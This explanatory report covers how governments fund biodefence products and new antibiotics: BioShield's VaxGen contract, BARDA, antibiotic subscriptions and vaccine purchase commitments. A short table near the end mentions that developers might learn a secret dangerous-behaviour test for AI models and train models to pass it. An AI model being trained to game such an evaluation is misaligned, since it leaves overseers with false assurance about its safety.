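### Why companies stayed away

Hardly anyone buys an anthrax vaccine for private use, and smallpox no longer occurs in nature, so the government is almost the only customer. *Renewing the Project BioShield Act* (Kadlec, 2013) lists what a company would want to know before entering such a market: how much the government will buy, at what profit, and whether Congress will keep funding the purchases. A biotechnology trade association paid for the study by Kadlec, who had advised President George W. Bush on biodefence, but any supplier with a single customer would ask these questions.

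Liability was another worry. Kadlec reports that the standard smallpox vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it. If 300 million Americans took it after an attack, 300 to 600 might die, and their families might sue the manufacturer.

Companies also could not test whether the products worked in people, because nobody can ethically expose volunteers to anthrax or smallpox. According to the National Academies' *Giving Full Measure to Countermeasures*, this made it impossible to license new drugs or vaccines against biological weapons until July 2002, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began to accept evidence from animals. Even then, companies could not be sure how the FDA would judge that evidence.

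Finally, drug companies had more profitable projects to invest in. Kadlec estimates that a new drug or vaccine takes more than ten years and more than $1 billion to develop. Even at the 50 largest companies, only about one candidate in six gets through all three phases of human trials. A company that takes that risk will usually prefer a disease with millions of paying patients. *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development* (Matheny et al., 2007) therefore recommended that BioShield offer revenues comparable to those of commercial drugs. A contract that only covered costs would not attract a company with more profitable options.

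### How BioShield was meant to work

Congress set aside $5.593 billion for purchases from fiscal year 2004 to fiscal year 2013. It approved the whole sum in advance so that companies would not have to worry about each year's budget, but released it in stages. The health department could commit up to $890 million in the first year and $3.418 billion by the end of 2008. Despite the guarantee, Congress could still take money back, and two general spending cuts soon removed $25 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's June 2007 report *Project BioShield*.

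A purchase went through five steps:

1. The Department of Homeland Security consulted 30 to 40 experts and decided whether a particular agent, such as anthrax, was a "material threat" to national security.
2. The health department estimated how much harm an attack would do and whether existing medicines were good enough.
3. The heads of both departments recommended a purchase to the president, who delegated the approval to his budget director.
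4. The health department signed a contract with a company, up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed.
5. The company finished the product, delivered it to the national stockpile and received the agreed price. If it missed the requirements or the deadline, the department could cancel and pay nothing.

The threat finding kept the department from spending the fund on unlikely dangers, but it also slowed the programme. Homeland Security had completed findings for four threats shortly after the law passed in July 2004, then issued no more until September 2006. A finding did not oblige the government to buy anything.

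BioShield chose its suppliers in advance, whereas an advance market commitment would have paid any company whose product met the standard. BioShield's approach gave the chosen company a firm order, but officials had to guess which company would succeed.

Some people doubted from the start that a promise to buy would be enough. In Senate testimony in October 2004, a month before the government signed its first BioShield contract, Kushan (2004) called the programme well designed but warned that assured purchasing and research funding "will only go so far".

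### The VaxGen contract

On November 4, 2004, the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small California company that had never licensed a vaccine. The contract was worth $877.5 million, or $11.70 a dose, and required VaxGen to deliver 25 million doses within two years. The full order would protect 25 million people at three doses each. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster.

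The fullest account of what went wrong is *Project Bioshield* (2007), an investigation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had been paying VaxGen to develop the vaccine since 2002. It was also paying a British company, Avecia, in case one of the two failed. When the health department placed its order, VaxGen was at least a year from finishing its mid-stage human trials and was still testing whether the vaccine would stay stable in storage, which is essential for a product that may sit in a warehouse for years. NIH officials told GAO they had thought it was too early to buy.

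One health department official put the chance of success at 80% to 90%, while a key VaxGen official said the company had put it at 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage usually has about a 30% chance and needs another five to eight years.

VaxGen took the contract even though paying only for results is supposed to deter firms that expect to fail. A 10% to 15% chance of receiving $877.5 million is worth between $88 million and $132 million, before the cost of making the vaccine. VaxGen's officials also told GAO that they had counted on the department to be flexible about the deadline. A large reward can therefore attract a firm with poor odds, especially if it expects to renegotiate.

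The contract then ran into trouble:

- **May 2005:** The department ordered 5 million doses of BioThrax from its maker, Emergent BioSolutions, as a stopgap. It ordered another 5 million a year later.
- **June 2005:** The FDA published draft guidance on using unlicensed products in an emergency. NIH officials had assumed that a vaccine about 30% of the way to a licence would be acceptable, but the guidance seemed to call for one 85% to 90% of the way there.
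- **January 2006:** The FDA told VaxGen what data it would need. It also said that in an emergency the government would use up its BioThrax first.
- **May 2006:** The department gave VaxGen two more years to begin deliveries.
- **November 2006:** The FDA blocked VaxGen's next trial because the company had not shown that the vaccine would stay stable.
- **December 2006:** VaxGen missed its deadline for starting the trial, and the department cancelled the contract.

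The department paid VaxGen only $1.5 million, according to Kadlec.

GAO found three main causes. First, the department had signed the contract before the vaccine was ready, which also cut short the NIH's development work. Second, VaxGen had accepted terms it lacked the people and money to meet. Its staff peaked at 120, and its chief scientist left during the mid-stage trials. Third, nobody had settled at the outset what data the FDA would require or how the government planned to use the vaccine.

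The health department rejected much of this. It said VaxGen's bid had included detailed plans and timelines that projected success, and that companies responding to an earlier request for information had suggested the schedule was achievable. But bidders gain from sounding confident, and VaxGen's private estimate was much lower. The department had no objective scale for judging how mature the vaccine was, so it had little basis for questioning the company's optimism.

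The department's argument about the FDA was stronger. VaxGen did not ask until December 2005, 13 months after it signed, what data emergency use would require. A more experienced company would probably have asked sooner. But the draft guidance did not exist when VaxGen agreed to its price, and under the fixed-price contract it had to pay for any extra tests itself.

VaxGen also believed that the stopgap purchase of BioThrax had raised the standard for its own vaccine. The department said the data requirements hadn't changed, and that by VaxGen's logic it could never buy an existing medicine while a better one was in development. But it conceded that the purchase made the new vaccine less likely to be used.

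### Covering market risk but not technical risk

The contract gave VaxGen a buyer and a price if the vaccine worked, which removed most of the market risk but left the company with almost all of the technical risk. When the vaccine proved unstable, VaxGen needed money to reformulate it, but the contract paid nothing until delivery.

The design worked as intended in one respect, since taxpayers lost less than 0.2% of the contract's value on a vaccine that failed. The Congressional Research Service adds that some BioShield cancellations should be expected, because one industry group estimated that more than half of all drugs fail in their last eight years of development.

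The failure cost $1.5 million, and it also left the country without a new vaccine after a two-year wait. During that time, the contract tied up about a quarter of all the money BioShield could commit before 2009.

The other early contracts show the same division between the two kinds of risk. The Congressional Research Service listed them in June 2007:

| Product | Supplier | Contract value | Did it need more development? | Deliveries by June 2007 |
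|---|---|---|---|---|
| New anthrax vaccine | VaxGen | $878m | Yes | None, cancelled |
| Existing anthrax vaccine | Emergent | $243m | No | Nearly complete |
| Radiation medicines | Fleming, Akorn | $39m | No | Mostly complete |
| Two antibody treatments for anthrax | Human Genome Sciences, Cangene | $309m | Yes | None |
| Botulism antitoxin | Cangene | $363m | Yes | None |
| Safer smallpox vaccine | Bavarian Nordic | $500m | Yes | None, just signed |

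The programme had received only products that already existed. American fuel policy later had the same weakness with ethanol.

### The 2006 correction

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of December 19, 2006 created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) inside the health department. BARDA pays companies to develop products that are too immature for a BioShield contract. The act also allowed the department to pay up to half of a BioShield contract's value before delivery, as the company reached agreed milestones.

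The NIH could now fund a product's early research, BARDA could fund its later trials and production scale-up, and BioShield could buy the result. This combined push funding with a pull mechanism.

Suppose a treatment costs $50 million to take through early trials and another $150 million to finish. It has a one-in-three chance of passing the early trials and, if it passes, a 60% chance of succeeding, or one in five overall. Suppose also that BioShield offers a contract worth $400 million after production costs.

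At the start, the company expects revenue of $80 million and costs of $100 million, so it stays out. The costs are the first $50 million plus a one-in-three chance of spending the other $150 million. If BARDA pays for the early trials, the company risks its own money only on treatments that pass them. It then expects $240 million in revenue for $150 million in costs, so it goes ahead.

The government could attract the company just as well by raising the contract to $650 million. Its expected spending would be $130 million either way, and the company's expected profit would be $30 million. But with the bigger contract, the company would have to find $50 million for a treatment that will probably fail. A large drug company might manage that. VaxGen relied on outside investors, who would want a high return for waiting. BARDA's support also lets the government see the trial results before it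 signs, so 60% of its purchase contracts lead to a product instead of 20%.

Development money arrived slowly. *Turning biodefense dollars into products* (Trull, du Laney and Dibner, 2007) reports that the new law set a budget of $1.07 billion for BARDA's first two years. But Congress at first provided nothing for 2007, and then moved $99 million from the NIH.

From 2009, Congress allowed BARDA to draw on the fund set aside for purchases. By 2012, Congress had moved $1.382 billion to BARDA and another $441 million to the NIH and the response to pandemic flu. Kadlec expected BioShield to spend only about $3.75 billion of the original $5.593 billion on products. The transfers gave companies more help with development but reduced the guaranteed market by about a third.

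### Did BioShield fail?

Early assessments were critical. Trull and colleagues found in February 2007 that biodefence funding had yielded only a handful of products for clinical development. Finlay wrote that the VaxGen cancellation had left BioShield without a significant success. Matheny and colleagues concluded that government policy had not attracted enough investment from the industry.

Kadlec was much more positive in January 2013. By then the health department had awarded 11 BioShield contracts worth $2.686 billion to seven companies and bought eight products for the stockpile. The FDA had licensed five of them and was reviewing the other three. BARDA and its predecessor had spent $1.6 billion supporting 80 candidates, and had ended 19 development contracts because companies missed milestones or products failed in testing.

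Joe Larsen, who has worked for both BARDA and the drug company Venatorx, attributes the difference to the change in funding. In *Project Bioshield 2006-2016*, he describes the programme's early mistake as "all pull, no push" and argues that companies need both.

The critics wrote only two or three years after the law passed, in an industry where a product can take more than ten years to develop. Their evidence showed that BioShield had not worked quickly, but not that it would never work. For example, Bavarian Nordic did not sign its contract for the safer smallpox vaccine until June 2007, and it completed its first delivery by July 2010.

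But the record up to 2013 is weaker evidence for BARDA than it first appears. The list from June 2007 already contained eight products besides VaxGen's vaccine. Four needed no further development, and the department had ordered three of the other four before BARDA existed. BARDA may have helped finish some of those three, but it cannot explain why companies agreed to supply them.

A better argument for push funding is that several of the early successes had received it from other sources. The health department paid two companies to research a safer smallpox vaccine in 2003, four years before it ordered one. Botulism antitoxin comes from horse blood, and in 2004 the department spent $50 million to process existing blood and set up horse farms. VaxGen had received development money too, so push funding did not guarantee success. The department stopped relying on push funding too soon and ordered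 a finished vaccine from VaxGen while the basic problems remained.

Later purchases fit Larsen's explanation better. He lists 13 drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and Ebola, ten of them licensed by the FDA, as well as treatments for burns and radiation sickness. Kadlec acknowledged in 2013 that few large drug companies had joined. Larsen's list includes Merck, Janssen and Amgen, although Amgen supplied two drugs that it already sold to cancer patients.

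The guaranteed market seems to have worked for products that were nearly ready, and for harder ones when someone also paid for development. Nobody can say how many of these products companies would have made with grants alone. However, a company that used a grant to finish a smallpox drug would still have needed the government to buy it.

### One buyer and often one seller

BioShield also made the government dependent on its suppliers. Emergent was the only company with a licensed anthrax vaccine, so the department had little room to bargain. In 2005 and 2006 Emergent charged it $24.27 a dose, twice VaxGen's price, though the comparison is not entirely fair because VaxGen never delivered at that price. Critics noted that Emergent had taken no development risk in return for the higher price. The company answered that it was meeting an urgent need with the only vaccine available.

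Emergent later came to supply more of these products. In 2007, Human Genome Sciences and Cangene held the contracts for the two antibody treatments for anthrax and the botulism antitoxin. Larsen lists all three under Emergent, along with two anthrax vaccines, so Emergent supplied four of the six anthrax products on his list and the only one for botulism. A problem at the company could affect several of the country's defences at once.

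SIGA Technologies depends more heavily on a single threat. It makes TPOXX, an FDA-licensed antiviral drug for smallpox. A smallpox antiviral accounted for 16% of BioShield's purchases up to 2012, or about $430 million. Since nobody catches smallpox naturally, SIGA cannot replace a lost government order by selling the drug to hospitals as a smallpox treatment. It has to look for foreign governments that will buy the drug, or for other uses.

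Hold-up is therefore a risk for both sides. The government can press SIGA for a lower price, but it may also have to accept a high one, or keep ordering more than it needs, because it has no other supplier if SIGA leaves. A fixed price applies only to the first contract, and both sides have to bargain again when the stock expires.

Products with an ordinary market depend less on government purchases. For example, BioShield bought Nuzyra, an antibiotic that doctors also prescribe for common infections. However, several other antibiotic developers have gone bankrupt despite having such a market.

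### What it costs to keep a stockpile

A vaccine bought for an emergency usually expires unused. GAO found that about $123 million worth of the anthrax vaccine BioThrax would expire in 2008 and another $106 million worth in 2009. It proposed that the armed forces, which give the vaccine to troops, use the older doses while the manufacturer supplied fresh ones to the stockpile.

The health department replied that this could save at most $25 million a year, and that different rules on funding and liability stood in the way. GAO pointed out that the military had bought $55 million worth of BioThrax in 2006. The department also objected to describing all expired vaccine as waste. That is reasonable, because a stockpile is a form of insurance and can be worth buying even if it goes unused. But a government that wants to maintain the stockpile also has to budget for replacing doses as they expire.

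The cost of replacement is still a problem. The Strategic National Stockpile received $1 billion for fiscal year 2026, according to the operating plan of the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the health department that runs the stockpile, BARDA and BioShield. In July, ASPR (2026) estimated that the stockpile would need about $6.5 billion over the following three years. If funding stayed at $1 billion a year, the stockpile would be about $3.5 billion short.

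Success adds to this burden. Apadula notes in *ASPR's PHEMCE Multiyear Budget (MYB) for FY 2025-2029* that responsibility for two products has moved from BioShield to the stockpile. Such a transfer frees BioShield to support new products, but only if the stockpile can afford to keep buying the old ones.

### From ten-year money to annual budgets

The original guarantee ran out in 2013. By then, both houses of Congress had passed bills to authorise $2.8 billion for the next five years, or about $560 million a year, the same as the original average. But an authorisation only permits spending, and BioShield now depends on Congress to appropriate the money each year.

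Its funding has not fallen as a result. Congress provided $780 million in 2022, $820 million in 2023 and $825 million in both 2024 and 2025, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), an industry group. Congress provided $850 million in 2026. Before adjusting for inflation, each of these sums is well above the original average.

A company that begins work on a drug today may need seven or eight years to finish it, and it can no longer be sure what Congress will provide by then. Congress can find money quickly in a crisis, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines, but a company preparing for an attack that may never come has to invest when there is no crisis.

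Support can change quickly. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes to cut BioShield from $850 million to $725 million and BARDA from $1.05 billion to $654 million. The Alliance for Biosecurity asked for $1 billion for BioShield and $1.4 billion for BARDA. Its members would benefit from the extra money, but the government's own experts named a far larger figure.

ASPR estimated in July that BARDA, BioShield and pandemic flu would together need $13.7 billion in 2027. The president requested about $1.7 billion for the same three programmes, an eighth as much. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) explains that its figures describe assessed need and do not replace the president's request. A company deciding whether to invest would be wise to rely on the smaller number, though even that was not settled when the fiscal year began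 in October. The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its own spending proposals for 2027 until November, in its *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*.

The programme's legal position is also unsettled. Core authorities under the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act expired in 2023, according to *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). On November 24, 2026, Trahan, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced a bill to renew them. BioShield continued after the lapse because Congress kept funding it through annual spending laws. But Trahan's office says the lapse created uncertainty for the companies and their supply chains. The main purpose of the 2004 law was to remove such uncertainty.

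### The $150 million antiviral prize

BARDA is also trying a different kind of pull mechanism. In 2026 it launched the SMART Antiviral Prize for drugs that can each treat several related viruses. The targets include dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya, for which the FDA has approved no such drug. In August, ASPR (2026) announced nine winners of the first stage and raised the total prize money from $100 million to $150 million.

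The winners, which include Stanford, Emory and Rockefeller universities and the companies Neomorph and Shionogi, each receive $2.5 million. The next stage will offer up to $52.5 million to teams that identify promising compounds and gather early evidence that they work. That would leave about $75 million for later stages.

The prize avoids two of the mistakes in the VaxGen contract. BARDA is supporting several teams rather than one, and it pays them as they make progress rather than only for a finished product. The first awards are partly push funding, since they reward a good proposal and pay for the next round of laboratory work, which suits research this early.

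However, the $150 million is shared among many teams, and Kadlec puts the cost of a single new drug at $1 billion or more. The prize also includes no promise to buy the resulting drugs. BioShield can buy only products for agents that Homeland Security has declared a material threat, and the 2007 list included none of the four viruses. A winning team may find customers among travellers or in countries where dengue is common. If it doesn't, it could have a working drug but no buyers, the same problem that kept companies out of biodefence before 2004.

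## New antibiotics: approved drugs that could not earn their cost

Doctors prescribe antibiotics every day, so the maker of a new one is unlikely to depend on a single government buyer as SIGA does. England alone dispensed 36.8 million items of antibacterial medicine in 2023/24, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Yet Wells, Nguyen and Harbarth report in *Novel insights from financial analysis of the failure to commercialise plazomicin* that most of the smaller companies behind antibiotics approved in the United States since 2010 have gone bankrupt or lost money for their investors.

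### Why a valuable antibiotic sells little

Bacteria that survive an antibiotic can multiply and spread, so the more often doctors use a drug, the sooner it stops working. Hospitals therefore reserve new antibiotics for patients whom older drugs cannot help. This is good medicine, but it removes most of the sales a company could make before cheap copies reach the market.

Hospitals also adopt new antibiotics slowly. Fortune (2019) explains that a hospital may review a drug three or four times before adding it to its list of approved medicines, so the drug may have almost no sales for several years. Patients who get it usually take it for days, whereas diabetes patients may take a medicine for decades.

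Some rare-disease drugs make up for low sales with a high price, but this is harder for new antibiotics because hospitals compare them with old ones that cost very little. In 2019 the new antibiotic plazomicin cost $945 a day, 17 times as much as colistin, an older drug for resistant infections. Medicare, the US public health insurer, pays a hospital one lump sum for a patient's whole stay, so the hospital pays the extra cost when a doctor chooses the more expensive drug.

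Much of the benefit of a new antibiotic goes to people who never take it. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that bacteria resistant to every older antibiotic will spread through a country's hospitals, and that the new drug would then prevent $2 billion of harm. The country should be willing to pay $40 million a year to have the drug available. A company that earns money only from doses would get nothing for this protection in 49 years out of 50. When the bacteria did spread, governments would probably press the company to keep the price down.

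### The bankruptcy of Achaogen

Achaogen, a California company founded in 2004, spent 15 years developing plazomicin, mainly to treat CRE, a group of gut bacteria that resist some of the strongest antibiotics. Wells and colleagues calculate that the company raised $770 million over that time, 71% from investors, 26% from public grants and 3% from charities. The public grants came to about $200 million, nearly half from BARDA, and paid for much of the early testing.

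The FDA approved plazomicin in June 2018, but only for complicated urinary tract infections in patients with few or no other options. A second trial, in patients with severe CRE infections, had recruited too few people to satisfy the agency.

| | Hopes when Achaogen went public in 2014 | Result in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Several severe CRE infections, including pneumonia and bloodstream infections | Complicated urinary tract infections only |
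| Price of a course | Up to $9,750, including an extra Medicare payment | $4,955 |
| US sales | $63 million, in one analyst's forecast | $0.8 million in the first six months |

At the list price, $0.8 million would have bought about 160 courses.

Approval also raised Achaogen's costs. The company had to hire a sales force, pay for manufacturing and run further studies that the FDA required. An executive later put the cost of the studies, surveillance and laboratory tests needed after approval at $35 million for one medical use of the drug. Achaogen lost $186 million in 2018, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Antibiotics biotech hits the wall in difficult times for market* (2019).

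A large drug company could have covered those losses from its other products. Achaogen needed new money from investors, who could see how little it was selling, and its bank had imposed strict conditions on a loan. Achaogen filed for bankruptcy on April 15, 2019. The Indian company Cipla bought the rights to plazomicin outside China for $4.65 million, plus further payments if the drug succeeded. The Chinese rights brought in another $4.5 million, according to Hogan Lovells (2020), the law firm that handled the sales. The two payments totaled just over 1% of what Achaogen had raised.

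Even at that price, Cipla struggled to profit from the drug. In July 2020, it withdrew its application to sell plazomicin in Europe because meeting the regulator's requirements would have cost too much, according to BioCentury's *Cipla’s withdrawal of antibiotic marketing application latest sign of AMR market failure* (2020). In early 2024, American hospitals could order the drug only through specialist distributors.

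VaxGen had a buyer for its anthrax vaccine but could not make the vaccine work. Grants helped Achaogen overcome the technical risk of developing a new antibiotic, but nobody had dealt with the risk that sales would not cover the drug's cost.

Some experts think the market valued plazomicin correctly. Its main trial showed only that it was no worse than standard treatment. It can also damage the kidneys and hearing, so hospitals have to monitor its level in patients' blood. But Wells and colleagues point out that patients in the small CRE trial had fewer deaths or serious complications on plazomicin than on colistin.

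Sales of rival drugs give each side some support. *Papers highlight challenges, solutions in developing antibiotics*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, CIDRAP, reports estimated sales of two new drugs for CRE in the year to January 2019: $92.7 million for ceftazidime-avibactam and $7.9 million for meropenem-vaborbactam. So a new antibiotic could sell, and plazomicin's weaknesses probably reduced its sales. But $7.9 million would not have kept Achaogen going either, since its basic operations cost more than $60 million a year.

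### Paying for access

Under a subscription, a health service pays a fixed yearly fee for access to an antibiotic, regardless of how much its doctors use. Suppose they prescribe 300 courses a year at £4,000 each. Ordinary sales would earn the company £1.2 million, while a subscription might pay it £15 million. Since prescribing more courses would not increase the fee, the company would have no reason to encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

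A subscription contract has to require the company to supply the drug when doctors need it. Otherwise, the company could collect the fee and save money by making very little. Subscriptions pay for access to the drug, whereas Project BioShield's contracts pay for a stock of doses.

### The English pilot and the UK-wide scheme

The British government proposed the idea in January 2019. In 2022, a pilot in England began paying for two drugs that already had regulatory approval, Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam and Shionogi's cefiderocol. The pilot capped payments at £10 million a year for each drug.

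NICE, the body that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS), usually estimates how much each patient gains from a treatment. For the pilot, it estimated the health gain to the whole population over many years. It also considered benefits an ordinary assessment would miss, such as keeping surgery safe and having a drug ready for an outbreak. The trials had not measured most of these benefits, so the estimates depended heavily on modelling and expert opinion.

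The later scheme, meant to cover the whole UK, uses a simpler method. Assessors score each drug and place it in one of four value bands, and drugs that score too low get no subscription, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. Each subscription pays between £5 million and £20 million a year, depending on the band. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024) reported a total budget of £100 million a year, enough for five drugs in the top band or twenty in the bottom one.

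Contracts initially last three years, and the health service can extend them to about 15 years in total. It can also move a drug to a different band after a review, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. This protects taxpayers if a better drug appears but makes later payments less certain for investors.

NHS England's 2024 invitation to bid, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England*, gave April 1, 2026 as the start date for the scheme's contracts, but a government progress report of December 4, 2026 says they will start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). A company the size of Achaogen could go bankrupt during such a delay.

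The pilot has shown that a health service can value an antibiotic without counting doses, and that large companies will accept a contract on that basis. Wells and colleagues say that subscriptions seem to be improving access to the drugs they cover, including cefiderocol. But nobody yet knows whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new antibiotics. Pfizer and Shionogi had finished their drugs before the pilot began paying, and a company that started work on a new antibiotic in 2022 would probably still be years from approval.

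### The PASTEUR Act in the United States

The PASTEUR Act would create much larger subscriptions in the United States. Five members of the House of Representatives reintroduced it in early 2026, its fourth introduction according to ContagionLive (2026). CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development* reports that the federal government would pay between $75 million and $300 million a year for each qualifying drug. Over ten years, those payments would total $750 million to $3 billion, the same range as in the 2023 version of the bill.

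Neither house has held a floor vote on the bill. Some lawmakers found it too complicated and doubted that it would produce really good drugs. The new version therefore scores each drug on novelty, benefit to patients and benefit to public health. A drug must reach a minimum score to get a contract, and a higher score earns a larger contract.

Later in 2026, two senators introduced the Stop Superbugs Act, which would help researchers run trials of new antibiotics. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* noted that Congress had still not adopted the PASTEUR Act. Push funding has been easier to get. In November the Novo Nordisk Foundation promised another $60 million over four years to CARB-X (2026), which funds early development and had supported Achaogen in 2018.

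### Exclusivity vouchers in the European Union

The European Union has chosen a reward that needs no new budget. A company that develops a "priority antimicrobial" can receive a transferable exclusivity voucher, which delays competition from cheaper copies of one medicine by a year. The company can use the voucher on the antibiotic or another of its medicines, or sell it once to another company.

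The EU published the law on December 3, 2026. Most of the wider reform applies from December 2028, but the voucher is available from December 23, 2026, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica* (2026). A consultation on the detailed guidelines runs until January 31, 2027.

Health services pay for the voucher through higher drug bills. Suppose a voucher delays cheap copies of a heart drug, costing health services an extra €200 million and earning the drug's maker the same amount. If the maker bought the voucher for €130 million, it would keep €70 million without having done anything about resistant bacteria.

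The law limits this cost in several ways, according to Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026). Companies cannot use a voucher on another medicine if its EU sales exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years. They must use the voucher in the fifth or sixth year of the chosen medicine's data protection, which gives makers of cheaper copies some warning. The EU will grant at most five vouchers, and the scheme ends after 15 years unless extended.

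A voucher also resembles a single payment at approval, which Wells and colleagues warn may not be enough for a small company. The €130 million in the example would have covered Achaogen's basic operations for about two years, but a new antibiotic can take up to ten years to become established. The European Commission can revoke a voucher if the company fails to supply the antibiotic, but only until the company sells the voucher.

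The same law allows member states to buy antibiotics together through subscriptions, which would provide steadier income, but participation is voluntary. Two days after the European Parliament approved the law, the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026) called for a national initiative to put the subscriptions into practice.

### Objections and replies

The 2023 version of the PASTEUR Act would cost about $6 billion, according to an estimate cited by Bio.News, an industry site. That is enough for two contracts of the largest size or eight of the smallest. Supporters reply that resistant infections already cost American hospitals a lot, $5.7 billion a year according to a congressional committee. But a few new drugs would prevent only part of that cost, so this does not show that the bill would pay for itself.

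Critics also worry about paying for drugs that add little. In 2026 Merck stopped selling the antibiotic Recarbrio in the United States, and CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* reported conflicting reactions. Brad Spellberg, a hospital medical director in Los Angeles, said the drug was not meaningfully different from several others and "was never going to be used". Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, an investor in antibiotic companies, replied that drugs doctors rightly hold in reserve will always earn little.

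Both can be right about Recarbrio. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University said that other drugs cover the CRE infections it was designed for, but that it was one of the few good options against some strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. A subscription should therefore pay for the gap a drug fills, which may be small even when the drug works well. The British bands and the scores in the PASTEUR Act are meant to do this. They will save money only if officials are willing to give low scores to drugs that companies have already spent years developing.

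The payments from one country may also be too small. The highest British fee, £20 million a year, is less than half what Achaogen needed for basic operations. By one estimate in Wells and colleagues' paper, a developer needs $350 million over ten years just to break even after approval, without repaying its investors or funding more trials. Defenders of the British scheme reply that the UK is paying only its share and that a company could collect similar fees from other countries. Japan and Canada have proposed or launched their own versions, and Sweden began a pilot in 2020.

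However, each country has a reason to wait for others to pay, because its patients will be able to use a new antibiotic either way. The United States is large enough to change this alone. Even the smallest PASTEUR contract would pay more each year than Achaogen's basic yearly costs, although repaying $770 million at that rate would take many years.

### Defensive tools that are worth most when rarely used

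Antibiotics are hard to sell because people benefit from having them available, even if they hardly ever use them. Some tools for AI safety and biodefence share this feature.

| Tool | Does most of its value come from being held ready? | What happens if people use it often? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve antibiotic | Yes | Bacteria become resistant sooner |
| Smallpox drug in a stockpile | Yes | The stock runs out |
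| Emergency shutdown for AI agents | Yes | The tool still works, but the agents are clearly unsafe |
| Secret test for dangerous behaviour in AI models | Partly | Developers may learn what is in it and train models to pass |
| Filter on a chatbot | No | It blocks more attacks |
| Repair to PHP | No | It protects more websites |

A fee for each use would be a poor way to fund the first three. The supplier of a shutdown mechanism would earn money only when something had gone wrong, and nothing for the years the mechanism was ready. A chatbot filter works on every request, so its seller can charge by volume without encouraging anyone to misuse it.

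The secret test is the closest match to an antibiotic because it can become less effective with use. An evaluator paid for each run would have a reason to run the test too often, just as a drug company gains from unnecessary prescriptions. A yearly fee would remove that reason, but the buyer would still have to check that the evaluator kept the test secret and up to date.

Outbreak monitoring is only superficially similar to new antibiotics, because its laboratories are busy even when alarms are rare. A yearly fee also suits it, since most of its costs are the same whether or not there is an outbreak.

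## Advance commitments to buy vaccines

England's antibiotic pilot paid for two drugs that Pfizer and Shionogi had already finished. Donors use advance market commitments (AMCs) to try to influence companies that are still deciding what to spend. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed AMCs in 2004 to encourage research on vaccines for diseases, such as malaria, that mainly affect poor countries.

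Donors first tried the idea on pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five every year in developing countries. A vaccine for rich countries had been on the market since 2000, and versions that covered the strains common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. The donors therefore wanted companies to finish those trials, build large enough factories and sell the vaccine at a price that poor countries could afford, rather than invent something new.

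### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007. Gavi, an international partnership that helps poorer countries obtain vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009, and the World Bank guaranteed the donors' money. The scheme had five parts:

1. WHO set a standard for the vaccine, including which strains it had to cover. An independent committee decided whether each product met the standard.
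2. Gavi invited companies to bid for ten-year supply contracts, under which they could charge no more than $3.50 a dose.
3. Each company received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the yearly supply it promised. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a promise of 30 million doses earned 15% of the fund, or $225 million.
4. The company collected its share as a top-up of $3.50 on each of its first doses, so it received $7.00 for each of them. When its share ran out, it had to keep supplying the vaccine for $3.50 or less.
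5. Each country decided whether to use the vaccine and paid a small part of the price, typically 20 cents a dose. Gavi paid the rest of the $3.50 from its own budget.

In 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. Each company's $225 million covered the top-up on about 64 million doses, or 21% of its 300 million total. A company that sold all 300 million at the maximum price would take in $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose.

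GSK and Pfizer promised more doses in later rounds and eventually secured 82% of the fund, according to *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity that campaigns for cheaper medicines. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier. It promised 10 million doses a year at $2.00 each, which earned it 5% of the fund, or $75 million. The AMC closed at the end of that year, but its contracts run until 2029.

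The AMC fund covered only part of the cost of the vaccine. Gavi contributed another $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2020.

### How many lives the vaccine has saved

By early 2020, three companies had developed suitable vaccines and countries had immunised more than 150 million children. Kremer and colleagues, who had helped to design the scheme, estimated that it had saved 700,000 lives. *The fight against pneumonia in five charts* (Joi, 2024) gives Gavi's totals to the end of 2023: 438 million children vaccinated with its support in 64 countries, and 1.2 million deaths prevented. Secure PCV's *Historic Milestone* reports that 71% of infants worldwide received three doses in 2025.

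*Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower estimate of the deaths prevented. It models 112 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2030 and estimates that the vaccine will prevent 697,000 deaths (range 359,000 to 1.04 million), only about 180,000 of them before 2020.

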